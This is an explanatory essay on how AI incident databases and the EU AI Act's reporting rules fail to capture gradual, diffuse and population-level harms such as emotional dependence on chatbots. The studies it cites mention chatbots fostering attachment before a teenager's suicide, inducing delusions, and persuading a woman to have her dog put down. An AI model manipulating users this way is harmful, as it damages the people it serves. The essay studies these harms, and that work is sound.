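# Why AI incident reporting misses cumulative and diffuse harms

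## What do AI incident systems record, and which harms are cumulative or diffuse?

AI incident reporting records cases in which an artificial intelligence system led to harm, using a common format so that others can find and compare them. These cases are called AI incidents. Definitions vary, and some also include longer-lasting circumstances or near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Non-profit groups and international bodies keep public databases of incidents, drawn mostly from news stories. A few legislatures have also required companies to report certain incidents to an authority.

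McGregor (2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* and named two models for it from older industries. The first was the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident database, which indexes each case by time, place, weather, severity, aircraft, operator and phase of flight. Aviation investigators distinguish accidents, which involve substantial damage or loss of life, from incidents, which substantially raise the risk of an accident. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. Deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, and McGregor gave the shared record of past failures much of the credit for safer flying. The second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, in which computer-security specialists give each publicly disclosed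 software flaw a number that anyone can cite.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability databases, which list weaknesses that someone might exploit, from incident databases, which record what happened, to whom and with what consequences. McGregor took his database's numbering from computer security, but its unit of record, an event, is the one used in aviation. The word "incident" reflects that choice. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, McGregor (2026) reviewed the words he had considered in 2018. "Accidents" and "failures" left out intended harm, and he had rejected "vulnerabilities, threats, hazards" as "not event-y". By the time of the talk, the database held 6,173 reports. Each report is one article or document, and several may concern the same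 incident.

Incident records help people learn from past failures, warn them of dangers they had not considered, and hold someone to account. In McGregor's 2020 paper, a product manager specifying a recommender system for children looks up the database's incident number 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate videos, and writes the product's requirements accordingly. In another example, a risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation finds the case of a man whom police arrested after software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Accountability can conflict with learning. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that systems rarely pursue both goals, because they require conflicting designs. People will not voluntarily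 report their mistakes to a regulator that can fine them. According to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, companies similarly worry that a plaintiff's lawyer could use a careful written account of how a product hurt someone against them in court.

Each purpose requires a case, meaning something that went wrong in a way an engineer could fix or a company could answer for.

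### Public databases and legal duties

Discussions of AI incident reporting often refer to three public databases. The AI Incident Database, now run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) both take submissions from the public, which editors then review. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, observe that these two databases get their material mainly from news and trade media. The third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, automatically scans reputable news outlets and is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, think it likely that the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database draw on substantially overlapping sources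 and share the limits of news-based reporting.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Journalists judged nearly every incident in such a collection worth reporting. McGregor (2020) treated the number of articles about an incident as a rough measure of public interest, and noted that the incidents with the most coverage are typically more damaging, more sensational, or both.

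The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, require companies to report incidents to public authorities, though only in what McGregor calls the most serious or safety-critical cases. Companies can consult their own logs, which journalists cannot. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the public databases hold mostly high-level information. By contrast, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI required signatories to supply the chain of events behind a serious incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and an analysis of its root cause. Legal reporting therefore promises far more detail than the public databases, but only about the events leading up to an incident.

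### The fields of a report

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, proposes the nearest thing to an international standard form. It selects 29 fields from 88 candidates in four existing schemes: the OECD's classification of AI systems, its product recalls portal, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. Ten of the 29 fields appear in at least three of the schemes, and the other nineteen fill gaps.

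Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, the submitter's identity, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. Severity runs from "hazard" to "disaster". The types of harm include physical, psychological, reputational, economic and environmental harm, as well as harm to rights and to infrastructure or the public interest. Optional fields include the date of first known occurrence, the country, the system's name and version, the organisation behind the system, the people affected, and a count of deaths, injuries or losses.

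*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a stricter form with 30 fields. These include the "exact date" of the incident, with the time where applicable, its location, the affected parties, the application's name and version, its developer, its deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use), severity, causes, and eight separate fields for kinds of harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that requires the dates when the incident started, when it was detected, and when it ended, defined as when the system returned to normal functioning.

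Many of these fields make sense only under certain assumptions. A date, and especially a pair of start and end dates, requires an event. Name, version, developer and deployer require a system that can be distinguished from others. "Affected parties" and a count of injuries require victims who can be identified, or at least counted. Agarwal and Nene are firm about the need for a system. They object to AIAAIC's entry on smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre because, they argue, the smog was not the outcome of any AI application. People who live near the turbines may well consider the smog a harm from AI, but under this schema there would be no application to name.

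The OECD's form leaves more room for cumulative and diffuse harms. It has a box for incidents linked to the interaction of several AI systems and a field for how widely a system is deployed, and it lets reporters tick "general public" as an affected group. But reporters can use these fields only once they have identified an incident.

### Four kinds of harm that fit the form badly

Cumulative harm builds up over time from many small contributions, each of them minor. A pupil who lets a chatbot write one evening's homework loses very little, but after three years of this the pupil may be unable to write an essay. No single evening caused the harm, so the date field in an incident report is hard to fill in.

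Diffuse harm is spread over many people, so that each bears little of it or cannot tell that they bear any. If an online grocer's pricing software overcharges a million customers by twenty cents each, they lose $200,000 in total, but hardly any of them will notice and none has much reason to complain. Even if the date and the system are clear, no victim comes forward to report the harm, and nobody could tell from a single receipt how severe it is.

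A statistical harm appears as a higher rate of some outcome in a population, but nobody can trace a single case to the cause. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants over fifty slightly more often than younger ones with the same record. A comparison of several thousand applications could reveal the gap. But any one rejected applicant might have been rejected anyway, and so cannot honestly state that the tool caused the rejection when filling in the field for how the system relates to the harm.

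Ecosystem-wide harm arises from many AI systems and their users together, and nobody can assign it to one system. For example, if thousands of sellers use a dozen different text generators to write flattering product reviews, shoppers eventually stop trusting reviews, including honest ones. Removing any one generator would change almost nothing, so the system and developer fields in an incident report have no correct entry.

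The categories overlap. The same harm can accumulate within each person, be visible across a population only as a rate, and come from many products at once. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "standing conditions" for ongoing harms across large populations that have no clear beginning, no point of resolution and no single incident to isolate. One of its examples is psychological harm from conversations with AI systems.

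### One form, filled in twice

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, a robotaxi (a taxi with no human driver) turns left at a junction, hits a cyclist and breaks her arm. In the second, people who talk to chatbots daily come to rely on them more over two years. They confide in the chatbot first, see their friends less, and grow distressed when the service is down. Few of them are near a crisis, and their average reliance rises only slightly each month. The fields below come from the OECD's framework, except for the end date, which comes from the template of Sidhu and colleagues.

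| Field | Robotaxi collision | Rising emotional dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | Robotaxi hits cyclist while turning left | A growing share of daily users depend on chatbots for company |
| Date of first known occurrence | 14 March, 6.42 p.m. | Empty: no day on which it began |
| End date | 2 April, when corrected software went into service | Empty: the chatbots worked normally throughout |
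| Country | The country of the junction | Every country where people use chatbots |
| System name and version | The driving software and its release number | Empty: several products, dozens of versions |
| Developer or deployer | One company | Empty: several companies, with unknown shares |
| Relation of the AI system to the harm | Direct cause | Contributing factor or overreliance, if researchers can establish either |
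| Affected stakeholders | The cyclist | "Consumers"; no particular person |
| Quantification of harm | One injury, one bicycle | Empty, unless someone has run a survey |
| Severity | Incident or serious incident | No clear answer |
| Type of harm | Physical, property | Psychological |
| Supporting material | Police report, video, vehicle log | Empty, unless someone has run a survey |

The collision fits the form easily. Perset and colleagues illustrate "direct cause" with a self-driving car that misreads road signals and crashes. The type of harm in the other column is also easy to record, since "psychological" is on the OECD's list and has its own field in Agarwal and Nene's schema. But the form cannot record when that harm began, which product caused it, or whom it hurt.

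Most of the empty fields are optional in the OECD's framework, and a determined researcher with a good survey could fill in all seven mandatory ones and submit the second form. Sidhu and colleagues' template lets a reporter mark dates and numbers of people as "unknown", and their guidelines on monitoring recommend that companies keep relevant indicators of slow or diffuse harms even where precise timing is impossible. But the template requires the model's name and version, so for a harm with several sources the reporter can only repeat that part of the form for each system known to have contributed. A report completed this way would be valid but of little use, because a product manager searching for failures of a particular system would not find it, and a regulator would not know whom to ask about it. It is also unclear whether the report should count as one incident or several million, a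 question that Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

Severity is hard to record for harms that aren't physical. Perset and colleagues describe the severity field in the OECD's existing monitor as mostly related to physical harm, with hazard, injury and death as its values. Gomez and colleagues had the same difficulty with their own, more elaborate scale, because emotional dependence matched none of its descriptions of severe harm.

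The form also requires details about the person submitting it. After the collision, that might be the cyclist, a police officer, the company or a local newspaper reporter. Diffuse harms have fewer likely submitters. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers and deployers may be unable to detect such harms themselves, in which case detection depends entirely on reports from the people affected. But someone who has gradually come to depend on a chatbot may be fond of it and may not regard the dependence as an injury.

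Dependence does appear in the databases when it leads to another harm. Jiao and colleagues describe a fourteen-year-old boy who formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. They coded the harm by its reported outcome, loss of life, so the months of attachment appear in the record only as the type of failure that led to it. They point out that a conversation as a whole can end in harm even if no single message crosses a safety threshold. If the boy had lived and kept withdrawing from everyone else, there would probably have been no news story for a database to collect.

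## How do public databases decide what counts as an incident or a hazard?

A news story enters a public database only if it fits that database's definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database defines one as an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." Because the harm need only be alleged, editors do not have to establish that it took place. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, contributors need only a plausible argument that it did. The word "event" narrows what qualifies. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the database's definition "eventy", meaning that a risk has to turn into a harm before it counts.

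AIAAIC's definition is stricter. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, quote it as "a sudden known or unknown event". The event must also become public and amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Read literally, this definition excludes anything gradual. A slow harm could still lead to an entry if it were connected with a sudden event, such as a lawsuit or a leaked company study, but the entry would then describe the lawsuit or the leak.

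The OECD's definition is much wider. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew on a review of more than thirty frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the way people build or use "one or more" AI systems, or a malfunction in them, leads directly or indirectly to harm. This includes harm to people's physical or mental health, critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The harm may fall on individuals, groups or society.

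Rising dependence on chatbots could qualify under this wording, because a circumstance needs no starting date, "one or more" systems can include several products, and "indirectly" covers a chatbot that is only part of the cause. Perset and Aranda write that smaller incidents could accumulate into a serious one, and that the phrase "event, circumstance or series of events" is meant to allow for this. They add that the harm from a serious incident can last a long time. An annex lists "cumulative effects" alongside one-off harms as something a reporting scheme might classify.

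The note on accumulation, though, covers only smaller incidents that each involve harm, and a pupil who hands one evening's homework to a chatbot has suffered hardly any. The word "circumstance" would have to cover that case, and the paper does not define it. The paper's summary also describes an AI incident more briefly as an event that results in actual harm, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article announcing the definitions, repeats this description. Both also print the full wording, but the short version is easier to remember and omits "circumstance", the word needed to include slow harms.

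### How the OECD's monitor turns news into incidents

The OECD's monitor applies the wide definition only after a program has divided the news into events. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps in use since November 2024. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model reads a summary of each group and discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label every article separately, and the group takes the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary, type of harm and severity from three of the articles, and a last check merges the group with an earlier entry if the two match. The process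 produces between ten and thirty incidents and hazards a day; the OECD gives both figures.

The monitor can therefore pick up a circumstance only when journalists report a related event. Rising dependence on chatbots isn't an event, so it would need something like a university publishing a survey about it. Suppose three newspapers cover the survey. One describes lonely people who are getting worse, and the other two warn of harm that might come. The monitor would label the survey a hazard because most of the articles treat it as one, even though the survey was about people already in difficulty.

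The monitor adds articles to an entry for four days after the event, which captures the peak of coverage for a crash or a scam. The OECD warns that the monitor will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. If newspapers covered chatbot dependence in March, in July and the following January, the monitor would probably create three entries, with nothing to show that the problem had grown between them. Even if the final check merged them, the monitor writes its summary and severity rating when it first adds an entry, so these would describe the problem as it stood in March.

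The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents. It plans to add public submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. If someone sues, a court may spend years establishing a pattern of harm, so rulings could add some slow harms that are missing from daily news.

### Cases that strain the editors' rules

Human editors have more freedom than a program that groups articles. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the more than 750 incidents then in the database and identifies the cases that editors had found difficult.

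The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of an incident without clear dates. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the decision process. The end of the harm is also unclear, since many children went into foster care and the financial burden on families was severe. The scandal could be recorded as one entry or as a separate entry for each family. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, Incident 101, so a scandal that led a government to resign counts the same in the database's total as one car crash.

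Disinformation campaigns may still be going on when the editors write about them. The editors gave a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own entry, but they recorded Russian campaigns in Latin America and against Western support for Ukraine as whole campaigns. Separate entries are harder to write when journalists merge many episodes into one larger story.

Other failures are easy to date but too frequent to record. A translation system can make the same sexist error for thousands of people. If a single chatbot held ten million conversations a day and gave dangerous medical advice in one out of every 100,000, it would produce a hundred harms or near harms daily. Recording them all would double the size of a 750-incident database in about a week.

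Some harms appear only in aggregate. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed content about election fraud disproportionately to the users who most doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether the recommendations harmed any individual who received them, but they see a considerable danger to society if polarised political debate is itself a harm. The database's editors include some aggregate harms by broadening what counts as an event, though they concede that these entries are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

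Two classification schemes that researchers have applied to the database show why. One, devised by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. It is difficult to know whether intangible harm occurred or only might have. The other scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, is used to identify the technical failure behind an incident. But a recommendation system that shows people more of what they already believe may be working as its owner intended, without any technical failure.

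### Variants

The database can record repeated harms as variants. Every new incident takes editors time and requires further classification, so McGregor and colleagues proposed a lighter kind of entry for harms that closely resemble a known one. A variant has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as an existing incident, and it is identified by the original incident's number followed by its own. Gender bias in Google Translate is Incident 59, so the twelfth similar mistranslation could become AIID:59.12 and need very little editing. In a blog post about the proposal, they also hoped to collect large sets of inputs that had led to harm, which developers could use to test new systems.

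This works well for failures that people notice one at a time. But every variant must itself be an incident, so the scheme cannot add up contributions that are harmless on their own. If a grocer's pricing software overcharged a shopper by twenty cents, the shopper would have to notice the overcharge and think it worth reporting before it could be recorded as a variant.

Variants also group cases by the AI system they share, but cumulative harm often builds up in one person who uses several systems. Someone who talks to three companion apps over two years may be worse off because of all three, yet those conversations can't be linked as variants because they involve different systems. A long list of variants doesn't show how common a failure is, either. A thousand variants could mean that the system fails often, that it has many users, or that a campaign group asked its members to submit reports.

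### Issues, hazards and near misses

By 2022 the AI Incident Database also had a backlog of reports that did not qualify as incidents but that its editors wanted to keep. McGregor and colleagues gave three examples. China had developed an AI "prosecutor", but the harm they expected from it had not happened yet. Slight changes to street signs could fool machine-learning software, but nobody had exploited this. An article had warned that deepfakes brought new risks to online relationships, but the editors wrote, "We lack a specific example." Unlike the first two dangers, deepfakes may well have already been hurting people who dated online.

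The editors created the category "issue" for reports of any alleged AI harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". They modelled it on the vulnerability lists used in computer security.

The OECD's equivalent is a hazard, which it defines as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to something worse, such as a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a disaster that a community cannot cope with alone. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The AI Incident Database counts them as incidents, so its Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, could be only a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's issues with the OECD's hazards.

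Hazard records don't suit slow harms that have already begun, because a hazard is a harm that has not happened yet. Perset and Aranda note that smaller hazards could accumulate into a serious one, but that too would be a harm that has not happened yet. A standing condition, as Gomez and colleagues use the term, is already hurting people and lacks only the boundaries of an event. If a million people are lonelier this year because of chatbots, a record stating that chatbots could plausibly make people lonely would wrongly present an actual harm as a possible one.

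The definition of an issue includes harm that has yet to "be detected", so it could cover a standing condition that nobody has measured. But the condition would no longer fit once someone detected it, and without an event it could not easily become an incident either. In practice, Paeth and colleagues write, issues are often "incidents waiting to happen". Many standing conditions are also hazards. Emotional dependence, for example, hurts people now and could also lead to a suicide. A hazard record would accurately warn of that risk but leave the present harm unrecorded.

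By 2022, the AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. McGregor and colleagues explain that the database was holding these reports back until there was a known case of the software misidentifying a Palestinian. They also considered treating the system's mere existence as a harm to Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination. But an incident has to be something that would not have occurred without the AI system, and the checkpoint's human operators might have imposed the same harms. They suggested filing the reports as issues, so that the database would not wholly exclude these "salient potential harms".

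"Potential" is the right word if the harm was a mistaken identification, which had not happened yet as far as the editors knew. But if the harm was the loss of privacy, it had already happened to everyone whose face the cameras scanned. Doubt about causation does not settle which category is right, because it would apply just as much to a future harm.

A similar confusion may affect records about work. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD's monitor for US incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024, when the monitor used an older classification method. Of the 600 results, 35 per cent were marked as future threats, compared with 25 per cent of all incidents in the monitor. In arts, entertainment and recreation, the share was 70 per cent. Some of these were no doubt forecasts, but others may describe harm that is already happening,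 such as an illustrator losing income as commissions gradually decline. Ledford found it unclear how to interpret "workers" and "future threat" in combination.

### What two studies found in the databases

Li and colleagues studied which harms generative AI has caused, to whom, and how. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept the 499 incidents in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. Two of the researchers coded each incident for the type of output, the people harmed, the nature of the harm and the failure behind it. Malicious use was the most common failure, occurring 198 times and often involving deepfakes, while hallucination occurred 56 times. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image.

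The study warns that because both databases define an incident as a single event, they are unlikely to capture harms that accumulate without one. Its examples include global warming and the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which researchers can measure only over months or years. The study's counts are consistent with this. Generative AI's heavy demand for physical and human resources appears as a cause only three times, and environmental harms are so rare that one chart omits them.

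Still, the warning is an inference from the definitions, and the study could not have tested it. Li and colleagues adopted the single-event definition themselves, left out the OECD's monitor partly because its definition was broader, and deliberately avoided speculating about long-term effects. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst immediate harm. For example, after a chatbot convinced a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that she suffered significantly. But they did not treat a copyright violation as a sign that artists would later lose their livelihoods. The near-absence of cumulative harm in their results therefore comes partly from the databases and partly from the coding.

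The missing harms also affect what one can conclude from Li and colleagues' main finding, that users of generative AI seem to get the benefits while others bear most of the harm. The missing harms include weaker critical thinking, psychological addiction and isolation, which Li and colleagues think may fall largely on users. If the data included them, it might no longer show this pattern.

A harm that builds up gradually can enter a database when it leads to an event that a journalist can report. In one case from the study, several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online portals. Li and colleagues added a category for cases like this, "overburdening ecosystems", which they had not found in earlier work.

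News stories rarely contain enough technical detail to explain a failure, so *From Incidents to Insights* examines how people reacted instead. It covers 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. Companies seldom volunteered much, and of the 163 reports that editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements of the kind the editors wanted. The richest evidence of public reaction came from incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes. After reports that fake nude images of pupils had circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, one pupil and her mother lobbied in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill.

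A lack of response to a recorded harm can also be informative. The study found very few responses to cases in which governments had harmed members of the public with AI, including through wrongful arrests. It warns that harms nobody challenges risk becoming an accepted fact of life. People also tend to get used to slow harms, but researchers can notice that nobody responded to a harm only if somebody recorded it. The study acknowledges that the database probably excludes harms that nobody has yet articulated or investigated well, so researchers cannot use it to study responses to them.

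### Which harms the news covers

Journalists favour what is surprising or controversial, and database contributors then select from what journalists report. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media, almost all from English-language reports. A handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One of them described stopping work on an incident when new articles added nothing new, or when time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of public interest.

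This selection leaves out some harms more than others. Li and colleagues expect news-based databases to overrepresent sensational subjects that the public understands fairly well, such as deepfake impersonations, and to underrepresent the unsanctioned use of AI at work or university, which people have reason to hide. Ledford suspects that entertainment is overrepresented among labour incidents because the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage, regardless of how exposed workers in other industries were. Ledford could classify only 57 of 721 incidents in the AI Incident Database as directly involving AI's effects on labour. Even for those incidents, the articles often mentioned labour only as background, so a reader looking for harm to workers could easily miss them.

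Coverage can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with harm. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that the AI Incident Database's figures rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Booth that this partly reflected greater media scrutiny. Reports of malicious use, particularly scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. We can't tell from the counts whether AI systems discriminated less that year or newspapers covered discrimination less because they had already run many similar stories. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that the share of some is declining. A theme's share can fall while the harm behind it grows, if coverage of other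 themes grows faster.

Psychological harm does get some attention. Booth notes a rise in incidents arising from people's interactions with computers, including cases in which chatbots induced delusions. These cases are striking, and each affects a particular person. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, told Booth that the erosion of rights, the loss of privacy and misinformation are less obvious in any individual incident but add up to significant harm. Reporters also have less new to say about a condition the longer it lasts, and Atherton worries that present harms will become "part of the background noise".

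## Which gradual harms must be reported under current law?

A company with a legal duty to report an AI incident must do so whether or not the press takes an interest. In the European Union, the AI Act's reporting duty can cover some gradual harms, mainly those that also breach laws protecting fundamental rights. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most capable AI models cover almost none.

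### The four outcomes in the AI Act

The AI Act calls a case that a company must report a "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the definition in Article 3(49). There must be "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four outcomes:

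- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

None of these outcomes has to be sudden. Serious damage to someone's health can develop over two years, for example. It is less clear what counts as an "incident or malfunctioning". The Act does not define "incident" separately, and it lacks the OECD's broader phrase "event, circumstance or series of events". A companion chatbot that makes its users dependent may be working as its maker intended, in which case it has not malfunctioned. Whether an incident has occurred then depends on whether the word means a distinct event or anything that leads to one of the four outcomes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the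 definition are undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised them.

The word "indirectly" helps the definition cover some gradual harms. AI systems often cause harm through a person's decision, as when software gives an applicant a low score and a recruiter then rejects her. The definition covers harm caused this way, even if the system is not the only cause. But the harm must still be severe enough. If a million people each become slightly lonelier, that does not count as serious harm to anyone's health.

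Outcome (a) refers to "a person", so providers would presumably assess health one person at a time. Outcome (d) mentions no person or owner, so it is easier to argue that many small losses or discharges add up to a serious one, though the Act does not address the point. Outcome (c) is the widest, because it is the only one without the word "serious" and it depends on whether someone broke the law, not on how much any one person suffered. Slight but persistent discrimination could therefore qualify even if no victim could prove a large loss.

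### Who must report, and when

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act falls on the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in each country where the incident occurred. The Future of Life Institute reproduces the text on its website about the Act (*Article 73*).

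High-risk systems include certain products and systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a compliance website, the listed areas include employment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. A general-purpose chatbot isn't on the list merely because people confide in it or pupils use it for homework. Article 73 therefore usually doesn't cover emotional dependence or the loss of writing skills, however serious they are.

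A provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A final deadline also runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The table gives the deadlines, with invented examples of gradual harms from high-risk uses.

| Outcome | Deadline after awareness | A gradual harm that might qualify |
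|---|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days | A man dies after software repeatedly reduces his welfare payments |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days | An employee becomes severely depressed after years of automated monitoring |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Control software wears out a power station's only turbine over several years |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread | A hiring tool puts older applicants at a small, constant disadvantage |
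| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Software at a water plant releases a little untreated waste every day |

It is hard to identify the day a company becomes aware of a gradual harm. A hiring-software company might see a small gap between age groups in January, suspect a problem in April and have convincing figures in September. The Act allows an incomplete first report followed by a full one, so the company need not wait until September to report. A reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report, but Article 73 does not specify how large a gap, or how many months of data, would establish that likelihood.

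After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule preserves evidence after a crash, but if a harm takes three years to appear, the provider may have replaced the software several times before anyone knows there is evidence to preserve.

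The AI Act requires providers to report only outcome (c) for AI in medical devices and for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. When an authority receives a report about fundamental rights, it must pass the information to the public bodies that protect those rights. An equality body that received similar reports about several employers might notice a pattern that none of the employers could see.

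### Widespread infringements

The two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement" seems promising for diffuse harms. The Act's definition of the term starts with "any act or omission contrary to Union law protecting the interest of individuals", and the rest concerns harm to people's collective interests across several member states. A regulator could apply it without identifying a particular victim, which would help with harms that can be detected only as a rate.

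The EU AI Act's provision on widespread infringements has two limits. First, it applies only if somebody has broken the law, and encouraging a lonely person to spend four hours a day with a chatbot may be harmful without being illegal. Second, the first paragraph of Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents but does not mention widespread infringements, which appear only in the third paragraph, where the Act sets the deadline for "the report referred to in paragraph 1". A provider could therefore argue that it has no report to submit if a widespread infringement is not also a serious incident. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) says that providers must report both, a reading that at least gives the third paragraph's mention of widespread infringements some purpose.

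In practice the gap may matter little. Discrimination large enough to be a widespread infringement would usually also breach fundamental-rights obligations, so it would already be a serious incident under outcome (c). Classifying it as a widespread infringement could then shorten the reporting deadline from fifteen days to two, the same as for a power cut, even if the harm took years to detect.

### The Commission's draft guidance

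The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and released a draft and a reporting template on 26 September. In its notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it promised clearer definitions, practical examples and an explanation of how the duty relates to other laws. It also hoped to align the EU's approach with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework. Alignment would help get gradual harms reported if it brought in the OECD's word "circumstance", but a template can't widen the legal definition.

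Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists the purposes the draft gives for reporting, including early warning for authorities, accountability for providers and timely corrective measures. For gradual harms, Article 73 serves early warning least well, because the duty to report begins only after one of the four outcomes has occurred. A provider whose figures show a harm building towards one of them does not yet have to report it.

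In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026 the Commission's website still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have followed. Providers therefore have no settled guidance on how remote an indirect cause can be, or on when harm to mental health becomes serious. The Act refers only to "health", which in ordinary language includes mental health. A stay in a psychiatric hospital would clearly count as serious harm, but two years of growing reliance on a chatbot, without a diagnosis or crisis, would be much harder to classify.

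### What the 2026 amendments postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amendments in full. The main requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

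The Omnibus did not move or amend Article 73. It also kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026), so the duty to report serious incidents is formally already in force.

It is doubtful whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the Omnibus postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027. An authority might reply that legislators deliberately left Article 73 unchanged and that Annex III is already public.

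The revised Article 111(2) also favours the provider, because it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts a company that sells a hiring tool today from Article 73, and the company would remain exempt after the rules arrive in December 2027 unless it significantly redesigned the tool. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

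This exemption could matter a lot for cumulative harm. The products most likely to stay exempt are those that hardly change, and they can keep doing the same small damage for a decade.

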